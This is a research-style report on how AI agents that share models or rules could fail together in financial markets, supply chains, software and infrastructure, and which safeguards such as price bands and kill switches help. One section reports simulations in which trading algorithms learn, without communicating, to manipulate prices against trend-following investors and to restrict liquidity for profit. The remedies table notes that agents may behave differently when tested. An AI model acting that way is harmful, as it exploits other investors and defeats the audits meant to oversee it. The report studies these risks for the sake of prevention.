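This independence reduced the models' profits, because following others is sometimes wise. In one session with uncertain news, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 reasoned that after a bad signal the asset was worth 30, so it would sell. But each earlier purchase was evidence that someone had received a good signal. The three extra purchases raised the odds of a high value to about 11.5 to 1, and a bad signal would have multiplied those odds by 3/7, leaving them at about 5 to 1. The asset was therefore worth about 83, well above its price, and Claude should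 have bought.

Hansen and Lee also told the models when herding was profitable. In the version with uncertain news, the models then herded in 47% of decisions. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. A trading firm would also tune its agents for profit, so the low rate of herding among untuned models may not hold in real use.

The economists then simulated 1,000 markets of 100 rounds each with these profit-seeking agents. Most markets reached the right price faster than before, and the final error was no more than 0.13 in at least three quarters of the markets. But a few got stuck at the wrong price after misleading early signals, and the largest error was 99.99 out of a possible 100.

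Changing the colours of the signals affected some models much more than others. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 often bought regardless of the signal, Nova Pro mostly followed its signals, and Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

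This is the clearest case in these experiments of a failure caused by a shared model. The signals were as accurate as before, and other models handled them correctly. In a market of only Claude 3.5 agents, every trader would have sold on good news and bought on bad news. The newer Claude model did not make this mistake, so an upgrade could have fixed the problem, but firms would first have had to discover the mistake.

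The low rate of herding is much weaker evidence about monocultures, which Hansen and Lee chose not to study. Each trader in the experiment receives its own signal, so even copies of one model often place different orders. Real agents may read the same news and interpret it the same way. Hansen and Lee note that using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike and their trades more correlated.

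### Why do other experiments give different answers?

Some laboratory markets with language models are unusually calm. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices typically stayed near the asset's fundamental value, whether the agents all used one model or several, and that the booms and busts common among human traders were rare. The agents' final portfolios also differed less in value than people's did, so in these markets greater similarity accompanied greater stability.

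*Machine Spirits* (2026) questions how far such results generalise. In a classic experiment with six agents and 50 periods, it found that models behaved very differently from one another. It suggests that earlier markets may have looked stable because researchers had tested few kinds of agent. Hansen and Lee also cite a study by Muntoni in which language models produced steadier prices than people did. That result changed with the prompt and the randomness setting.

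The type of AI also affects how investors behave. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Some used Q-learning, in which an algorithm tries actions repeatedly and records the reward from each. These investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might default. Language models had more varied beliefs, so they coordinated less well and the outcome was harder to predict. A regulator who had tested only one type of AI would therefore have misjudged how the other behaves.

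Agents that disagree on ordinary days could still share a hidden weakness. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, distinguish between agents that make similar forecasts and agents that describe the market to themselves in similar terms. An invented example shows the difference. Two agents both track the price trend and trading volume, and forecast returns with these formulas:

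- Agent A: 0.5 × trend + 0.5 × volume
- Agent B: 0.5 × trend − 0.5 × volume

On a calm day with a trend of 0 and a volume of 1, A forecasts 0.5 and B forecasts −0.5, so they trade in opposite directions. If the trend drops to −10, their forecasts are −4.5 and −5.5, and both sell. A test on calm days would therefore make A and B look very different. An agent that also tracked companies' earnings might buy when A and B sell.

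Qiu and Han prove an upper limit on the gap between two agents' forecasts. The limit depends on how differently the agents encode the market and how differently they weigh what they encode, and it falls as their encodings become more similar. Qiu and Han also describe how a calm market could become dangerous if low volatility makes risk look small, agents take larger positions, and a shock then makes them all sell. Their agents are small forecasting networks rather than language models, and Qiu and Han present the effect on market stability as a hypothesis.

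### When do AI-managed savings all leave the market?

Agents can act alike in two ways that affect the whole market very differently. In crowding, they all move money from one group of shares to another, such as from airlines to banks, which lowers prices in the first group and raises them in the second. In synchronised liquidation, they all reduce their total holdings of shares at once.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models clients whose savings are managed by AI agents from a few providers. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. Their views of 20 large US companies are correlated, and Kohli took the main estimate of that correlation from Ross and colleagues. The model implies that millions of clients act like about two independent investors, but this result applies the earlier estimate to a new setting and is not separate evidence that AI agents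 are alike.

Half the agents also have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when prices become more volatile. Three in ten have a loss limit, which halves a client's shareholdings after a 15% loss and restores them after a partial recovery. The agents trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large market moves.

Kohli measures how far the agents themselves push the market down over five days, and reports the fall exceeded in only 1% of periods. This fall was 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The increase came mostly from automatic selling. The agents' falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser with identical views, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

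Concentrating clients on fewer models did not make these falls worse, because a view that one company is better than another leads to a purchase as well as a sale. This result depends heavily on the simulation's limit on agents' views, which can only tilt a client's portfolio modestly away from a long-term plan. Advice from a popular model to leave the stock market altogether could cause a liquidation if it reached millions of people.

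Kohli comes close to testing this by making agents too pessimistic for five days. The table shows how far the market fell as a result.

| Who receives the false information | Resulting fall |
|---|---|
| All agents, one dominant provider | 1.22% |
| All agents, ten equal providers | 1.28% |
| Only agents of a provider with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| Only agents of a provider with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
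| Only agents of a provider with 10% of clients | 0.19% |

Spreading clients over more providers greatly reduced the damage from a fault at one of them, but did not help when every provider had the same false information. This result matches the simpler arithmetic of shared errors. Kohli and the critics of monocultures can both be right, because they have different failures in mind.

### Replaying past crises

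Kohli also replayed real share prices from seven crises and added agents that managed 10% of the market. The table shows five of those crises. "Safeguards" means slower trading, more varied risk rules and a limit on the agents' trading, applied together.

| Crisis | Fall without agents | Change due to agents | Change with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the hedge fund LTCM, 1998 | 25.3% | +2.5 points | +0.7 points |
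| Global financial crisis, 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Euro crisis, 2011 | 18.8% | +1.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Covid-19, 2020 | 39.7% | +8.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Bear market, 2022 | 17.8% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |

The agents did the most harm in fast crashes. In the 2008 simulation, they sold early, which pushed prices down sooner, but they started buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

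These figures illustrate the model's behaviour and are not forecasts. Each is an average of three runs, and the estimate for 2020 with safeguards has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it could be close to zero. Other investors in the simulation don't change their strategies in response to the agents. In reality, some might buy the cheaper shares, and others might sell before the agents did. The model also advances one day at a time, so it can't show what would happen within minutes.

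### Which changes reduced the selling?

Kohli tested each possible remedy on the same simulated markets and clients, with agents managing 5% of the market. The percentages below are changes in the severe five-day fall, with 95% margins of error.

| Change to the agents | Effect on the severe fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Twice as much personalisation of views | +6% (±3) |
| Large random changes to views | +12% (±4) |
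| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Varied settings for risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| A limit on agents' trading after heavy flows | −35% (±4) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (±4) |

Random changes to agents' views made matters worse because they led to constant trading, which also cost clients up to 2.3% a year. The three successful changes (a trading limit, slower trading and varied risk rules) had no measurable cost to clients when combined. The limit restricted the agents on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when used with the other two changes.

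The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the severe fall by 65%, and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Clients' portfolios differed, so they already reached the loss limit at different times, whereas the volatility targets all responded to the same market-wide rise in volatility.

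These tests also suggest what regulators might measure. Kohli created 240 simulated economies with random settings and used data from the first half of each to try to predict severe falls in the second. A measure based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation, while the concentration of providers explained none. But the measure came from the same model used to generate the economies, and it has not yet been tested on real trading data.

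### A different danger: speculators that plan together

AI agents could also destabilise a market without making a mistake. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which trading algorithms learned to manipulate prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, with an added ability to plan for the effects of their actions.

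The working paper *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025) models a market where some investors buy because the price has risen and arbitrageurs are too constrained to keep the price at its true value. When good news arrives, the informed algorithms buy together and push the price above the asset's new value. The trend-following investors then buy too, and the algorithms sell to them at a profit. Goldstein calls the reversal "crash-like".

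Each algorithm learns from experience that this pattern is profitable, without communicating with the others or being told to cooperate. The algorithms aren't repeating a shared error, so their similarity is not the cause in the sense that matters for a correlated failure. Replacing some of them with different models would not obviously help if the replacements could learn the same strategy. A regulator would have more reason to look at incentives and at the investors who follow the trend.

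In related simulations, algorithms learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which raised their profits but reduced liquidity. When there was little random trading, they did this because aggressive trading led to retaliation. When there was a lot, they did it because a few bad experiences had led them to stop trying aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". The second case is closer to a shared error, since similar learning methods led several algorithms to learn the same wrong lesson.

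Simulated trading experiments show that coordination without communication is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen. An algorithm that learns to exploit trend-followers in a simulation may fail in a market where those investors adapt or a regulator intervenes. Goldstein is therefore too optimistic in arguing that such experiments predict real behaviour well because AI agents, unlike people, have no information about whether they are in a laboratory.

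### When does a shared model steady a market?

Agents running on the same model can steady a market if they have a sound estimate of value and are free to act on it. Agents managing people's savings would often lack that freedom. An agent may correctly judge that shares have become cheap and still sell them because its client's risk rule requires it, and a more accurate model would not prevent that sale.

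Accurate agents also need a market deep enough to absorb their orders. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the price moves each round by the average order times a constant that is larger in a thinner market. Gemini's agents ordered about 1.5 shares for each dollar of underpricing. If the constant rises above about 1.3, their orders push the price past the asset's value by more each round, as with the 300 identical buyers in the earlier example, even if the agents estimate that value correctly.

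Sharing a model is most dangerous when the model itself causes the mistake, as with Claude 3.5 and the colours, because agents running other models would then trade correctly. It is less of a problem when the mistake comes from information that every agent receives or risk rules that every agent follows, because using a mix of models would not change the information or the rules.

The simulations leave out much of what made the 2010 crash so severe. The market maker in Ross and colleagues' test always offers to trade within a fixed spread, and the one in Hansen and Lee's experiment always accepts the next order. Neither can cancel its offers and leave, as many trading firms did in 2010. An agent that prices shares well might still stop trading during a crash, but these experiments did not give that choice to any agent the others relied on for liquidity.

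## Does the lesson carry over to agents outside financial markets?

Flash crashes were fast because every trader could react to one shared price and trading was continuous, so one program's sale could trigger another's within milliseconds. They were mostly reversible because the assets' underlying value hadn't changed, other investors were ready to buy at low prices, and in 2010 the exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades.

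Agents that do other kinds of work have some of these features and lack others. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Agents' work | What agents change for one another | Speed of reaction | Normal state | Who has reason to step in | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Shared code and test servers | Minutes to hours | Last working version | Maintainers | Usually, but not a data leak |
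| Handling customers | Usually nothing | Seconds | The company's actual policy | Managers, once customers complain | Often, with a refund |
| Buying goods | Stock, delivery times and prices | Hours to weeks | Ordinary demand | Sellers with spare stock | Usually only before delivery |
| Triaging patients | Waiting times | Minutes to hours | Correct diagnosis | Staff who notice the error | Not if treatment comes too late |
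| Running infrastructure | Load on shared servers | Milliseconds to minutes | Ordinary load | Engineers on call | Settings, but not lost service |

Infrastructure is most like a market in its speed, and purchasing is most like one in that outsiders can profit by correcting the problem. Customer service is the least like a market because, as with the travel-booking agents, one agent's mistake doesn't make the next agent more likely to err.

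### Errors that coincide without spreading

Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program, then running all the versions and using the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

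Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The students were told not to discuss the work, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Some made the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. People who share no code can still make the same mistakes because they find the same part of a problem hard.

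In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They obtained 48 acceptable versions from five agent systems, in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was again geometry. When the instructions asked about the smallest circle containing three points, many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

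Majority voting still helped. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. Part of this gain came from outvoting one very poor version that accounted for more than half of the single-version failures. About 68% of the groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that voting removed most of the errors that only one version made, but not the shared mistake when two of the three versions contained it.

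A broader test found smaller benefits. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed.

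These programs had no effect on one another. The harm came from losing a second opinion, which is also the main danger when agents triage patients. A patient whom one hospital wrongly sends home can go to another, but this helps only if the second hospital's system doesn't make the same mistake.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often every available system fails the same person or input. It used 11 datasets of text, images and speech, each with answers from three commercial systems. On one dataset of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472) expected if their errors had been independent.

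Differences in difficulty could explain part of this gap, but explaining the results across the datasets this way would require about a quarter of the examples to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Improving one company's system did little for people whom every system had failed. When Amazon's system for judging the tone of Chinese restaurant reviews improved in 2021, it corrected 78 errors that both its rivals also made, but introduced 78 others that both rivals also made.

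Toups and colleagues studied systems that date from 2020 to 2022, before today's language models. Kim and colleagues later tested language models and found that they also tend to share errors.

The closest evidence on triage comes from 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two AI models and two dermatologists had classified as cancerous or harmless. The two models were right or wrong together more often than expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between the two dermatologists was even stronger. Replacing doctors with models therefore doesn't necessarily make diagnoses more alike. But the models failed together more often than expected on the darkest skin and slightly less often than expected on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no such difference.

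### One faulty file on millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the computers crashed because the update made the software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it.

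This was an almost perfectly correlated failure with no feedback. One crashed computer didn't pass the fault to the next, so the number of crashes depended on how many computers received the file. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. In a market, the price might have recovered in that time. But withdrawing the file didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, so someone had to repair each of them by hand.

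*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were patient-facing, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical records. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The disruptions were inferred from internet scans, which can't show how many patients were harmed. Chance outages explain little of the total, since hospitals' connections for sharing records had 128 outages on the day of the CrowdStrike failure, compared with about six on a normal day.

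The faulty file contained settings rather than an AI model, but a company could distribute a new model version or set of instructions to its agents in the same way. Firms that chose different foundation models could also fail together if their agents used the same security program.

### How agents can affect one another without a price

Some computer systems have feedback loops like those in markets, but the loops run through a queue instead of a price. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. If a client gets no answer within nine seconds, it sends the request again, up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the load returned to normal, the queue was still full.

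Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes nine seconds to reach the front. Clients then give up and try again, while the server works through requests they have already abandoned. If every attempt failed, retries would raise the load from 9.5 requests a second to 38. In the simulation, the queue recovered quickly when the researchers cut new requests to 8 a second.

AI agents that keep retrying a shared database or model could cause the same problem, even if the agents themselves ran on different models. Unlike a falling price, which attracts bargain hunters, a long queue doesn't attract extra capacity unless the operator has arranged for more servers.

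Failures like this happen in practice. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 self-sustaining failures at 11 organisations, in which retries sustained more than half of the failures. An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025 also outlasted its first cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes how two automated programs that update internet addresses got out of sync, and one deleted the address records for a widely used database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* shows that the database's own errors lasted just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted 14.5 hours. Amazon limited some operations, such as starting new virtual servers, to help the remaining systems recover.

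Agents can also affect one another when one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose coding agents at a large company often copy existing code, and each faulty piece leads to 1.2 new faulty pieces on average, so the fault keeps spreading. If a reviewing agent catches three quarters of the copies, each faulty piece leads to 0.3 new ones, and the spread soon stops. But if the reviewer runs on the same model as the coding agents and catches only a tenth, each faulty piece leads to 1.08 new ones, and the fault continues to spread.

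In this case, similarity itself increases the feedback gain, because it weakens the check between one agent and the next. In a market, replacing varied sellers with identical ones doesn't necessarily change the gain.

### A hundred purchasing agents and one false warning

Suppose that 100 manufacturers each use 100 valves a week and let AI agents order them. All the agents run on the same model and buy from the same supplier, which can make 12,500 valves a week. The agents read a false report that a fire has damaged the supplier's factory, and each orders an extra week's supply. Together they order 10,000 extra valves.

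Spare stock absorbs sudden orders much as depth does in a market. If the supplier has 10,000 spare valves, it can ship them, and nothing else has to happen. If it has none, the extra orders add 0.8 weeks to the delivery time (10,000 valves at 12,500 a week).

If each agent then orders enough to cover the longer wait, together they order another 0.8 weeks' supply, or 8,000 valves. That adds another 0.64 weeks to the delivery time, which leads to more orders, and so on. The gain is 0.8, so the extra orders eventually total 10,000/(1 − 0.8), or 50,000 valves. Deliveries then take four weeks longer than usual because of a shortage that the false report caused. The next table shows how the result depends on the agents and the supplier, assuming the agents reorder before the supplier can clear much of the backlog.

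| Situation | First extra orders | Gain | Total extra orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 0.8 | 50,000 |
| Half the agents run on a model that disbelieves the report | 5,000 | 0.8 | 25,000 |
| The supplier can make 20,000 valves a week | 10,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Agents don't react to delivery times | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Agents order 1.25 weeks' supply for each week of delay | 10,000 | 1 | No limit |

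Using a second model halves the first wave of orders but doesn't change the gain, because agents on both models react to the delay. In the last row, orders grow until the firms run out of money or storage space.

Experiments make such overreactions plausible. In the beer game, a simulated supply chain that researchers often use, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. People tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order too much. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents make the same mistake and describes budget caps that one research team added to stop panic ordering.

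In another simulated supply chain, *MANGO Arena* (2026), the variance of the retail agents' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard restocking rule. The agents tended to order nothing for a while and then a lot. Even so, customers received at least 94% of what they wanted in every game, so large swings in orders don't always lead to empty shelves. If 100 firms placed their large orders at different times, many of the swings would cancel out, but a false warning could make the firms place those orders at the same time.

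But copies of one model won't necessarily place identical orders. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), agents' decisions varied between runs even when demand was the same. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents amplified orders along the supply chain, but their orders varied much less than people's.

Different models can also favor different products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had agents choose products in a mock online shop, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would give the same products very different market shares. Newer models have since replaced all three, but if the difference persists, shoppers who use a variety of models would be less likely to buy out one seller's stock. However, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that a model update can shift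 market shares substantially. An update could therefore lead many shoppers' agents to switch products at the same time, even without any false report.

### What a cascade and a quick recovery would require

The valve shortage grows only because the agents react to a delay that their own orders lengthen. They must also react strongly enough to bring the gain close to 1, and quickly enough that neither the supplier's spare capacity nor a sceptical manager stops them first. If the agents ordered once a month, someone would probably phone the supplier before the shortage grew.

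Correcting the report may not end the shortage, because by then the delay is real. A firm that cancels its extra order while the others keep theirs could run out of valves. In a flash crash, by contrast, the first investor to buy at the low price stands to profit. A company with spare valves to sell could similarly ease the shortage, but a specialised part may take months to make.

If all the firms can cancel without penalty and trust one another to do so, the backlog could disappear within hours. If their orders are binding, they have five weeks of surplus valves on the way and may order nothing for that long. The supplier would finish making the surplus in four weeks and have nothing to make in the fifth, so its own suppliers would lose orders too.

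Failures by coding agents are more likely to be fixed quickly, because a company can usually restore the last working version of its software without waiting for other companies to do the same. In medical triage, an error may cause permanent harm even without a cascade, because the correct diagnosis can come too late for the patient.

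## Which safeguards worked in markets, and would they work for AI agents?

After the 2010 crash, US and European regulators mainly tried to interrupt runaway trading and block dangerous orders. None of their main rules requires firms to use different programs. The record of these rules is therefore useful evidence about how to stop feedback through a price, but it provides little evidence about how to deal with a shared model.

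### How the main safeguards work

| Safeguard | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | US exchanges | Keep a share from trading far from its recent average price |
| Market-wide halts | US exchanges | Pause all shares after a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500, and close the market after a 20% fall |
| Pre-trade limits | Brokers | Reject orders that are too large or badly priced before they reach an exchange |
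| Kill switches | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Cancel a firm's waiting orders and stop it from sending more |
| Algorithm testing | Trading firms in the EU | Checks a program's behaviour before it trades |

Price bands apply to one share at a time. The exchanges' limit up/limit down plan, or LULD Plan, sets them around a reference price, which is the share's average over the previous five minutes. The bands are 5% above and below that price for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. If a large company's share has averaged $100, nobody can sell it below $95. Once the cheapest offer to sell reaches $95, a 15-second countdown begins. Unless buyers accept or sellers cancel every offer at that price before it ends, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

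The bands move with the average price, so they stop sudden drops but not gradual declines. A share that fell by 1% every minute would stay within about 4% of its reference price, so it could lose 45% in an hour without triggering a pause.

Circuit breakers are rules that pause or limit trading after a large, fast price move, and the best known are market-wide halts. The US had these halts before 2010, but they didn't trigger on 6 May because they required a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down just over 9% at its lowest. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reported that the SEC approved lower triggers along with the price bands.

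The SEC's market access rule of November 2010 requires brokers to apply pre-trade limits, which automatically reject orders that would take a client past its credit limit or that look like mistakes. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these limits among the improvements in the US market. They probably would not have stopped the fund's selling in 2010, because its program sent many orders of ordinary size, as its owner intended. A limit on how fast the program could sell might have helped more.

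The rule also depends on how well firms apply it, and a kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem and knows what to switch off. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC later found that Knight's controls had been inadequate. Knight's staff had trouble finding the fault, and they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly.

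Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market before using them. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, and must check that their systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. But each firm tests its own programs, so fifty firms could all pass with programs that would sell at the same moment.

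### The halts of 24 August 2015

The price bands were tested hardest on a Monday morning when US shares opened sharply lower. According to the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 but had risen past its opening price five minutes later. After the opening, trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times normal, while the depth of their order books was down by more than 70%.

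Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that trade like shares. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

Some funds hit their price bands repeatedly. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds with listed options. Of these, 90 had at least one trading pause, 50 had more than four, and one had 11. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* argued that the five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to settle.

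Funds with nearly the same holdings fared very differently, so the companies they owned can't explain the difference. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures. An iShares fund tracking the same index strayed far from it, and trading in the fund was paused twice. Between the pauses, its spread grew to more than 250 times its usual size.

### How a halt in one market can harm another

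A fund's market maker needs to know what the fund's shares are worth. Suppose a fund held $100 of shares at Friday's prices. On Monday, 60% of them are trading and have fallen 5%. The other 40% aren't trading, and the market maker thinks they could have fallen between 0% and 20%. The fund is then worth between $89 and $97, and a cautious market maker will offer about $89. If the untraded shares turn out to have fallen 5% too, the fund was worth $95. Anyone who sold at $89 lost more than 6% because part of the market was closed, and the low price may have triggered a pause in the fund as well.

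The market maker also can't hedge by selling shares that aren't trading, much as currency traders couldn't hedge with futures during the 2016 halts.

Conditions on 24 August were right for this kind of spread. Futures on the S&P 500 stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Options on the paused funds went longer without firm prices than other options did, even when the time during pauses is excluded. But the SEC describes this analysis as exploratory, and thinly traded funds were much more likely to be paused. Of the 48 most heavily traded funds, one was paused, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded. Thin trading could have caused both the pauses and the missing option prices.

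Bad data also kept the market-wide halt from triggering. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for any New York-listed stock that hadn't started trading yet. If half of an index by value is down 8% and the other half still carries old prices, the index shows a fall of only 4%. At current prices, the shares in the S&P 500 had lost about 8%, but the official index fell 5.2% at most and never reached the 7% that triggers a halt.

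In 2017 the exchanges changed their rules so that none of them may resume trading a paused share until the share's main exchange has held an auction, which gathers buyers and sellers in one place. If the auction produces no price within its permitted range, it continues and the range gradually widens. The exchanges reported that reopenings went smoothly afterwards, including during the volatile markets of February 2018.

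The bands have a reasonably good record. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made them permanent, more than 90% of the 15-second countdowns ended within five seconds. Using some of their methods, SEC economists found that the bands reduced extreme temporary price swings more than the simpler pauses they replaced. Another study found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares, but it covered a period when a share that opened without a trade could get an inaccurate reference price. Pauses became much rarer once the exchanges fixed this.

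Wide price bands let bad trades through, while narrow ones stop trading when a price is moving for good reason. When the exchanges proposed narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, their own data suggested that countdowns and pauses in shares could quadruple. The exchanges expected traders to adapt, and the SEC accepted the change on condition that the exchanges study the results.

### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

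Investors who expect trading to stop may hurry to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn to the level that triggers the halt.

The most famous example is from China in January 2016. A new rule paused the market for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and closed it for the day if the index fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% within about seven minutes of the market reopening. On 7 January, it reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, and the market closed after only about a quarter of an hour of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night, saying it had done more harm than good and citing a magnet effect.

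The two triggers were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to rush. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency. The index also dropped about 5% on 11 January, when no halt was expected. So the rule probably sped up the selling without being its main cause.

In theory, the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled a market in which investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares therefore sell some beforehand, which lowers the price and makes the halt more likely. Evidence from real markets is mixed. In Taiwan, David Cho and colleagues found that share prices rose faster as they neared their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower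 one.

The US market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% trigger, so these halts did not repeat China's experience. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for traders to rush to sell before trading stopped. Prices also fell further after three of the four halts. A pause can give buyers time to arrive when a price has fallen too far, but it can't reverse a fall caused by real bad news.

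AI agents might make the magnet effect stronger, because they can all calculate how close the price is to triggering a halt. If agents with a feedback gain of 0.5 doubled their selling to exit before a halt, the gain would rise to 1. Agents that share a model might all start this extra selling at the same price. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

The remedies proposed for joint failures among AI agents address different causes:

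| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses and kill switches | Reactions through the price | May remove buyers or cut off other markets |
| Checks on shared data | False information | Separate sources may copy one another |
| A variety of models | A shared model's mistake | Other models may be weaker or make the same mistake |
| Audits that compare agents across firms | Finds likenesses that no firm can see alone | Agents may behave differently in a test |

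Pauses and kill switches have the best record, and they work much the same way whether the traders are people, simple programs or AI agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed a version for AI in a speech on 30 June 2026, but did not propose a rule. The speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), suggested that simulations could help show whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

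Breeden said in the speech that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", because existing ones weren't designed for autonomous agents. Reuters made this sound firmer, reporting that the Bank had signalled a need for bespoke AI regulation (Seers, 2026). Breeden also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything agents do. That seems right for trading, where a person who needs 30 seconds to approve an order would miss an entire crash like the pound's.

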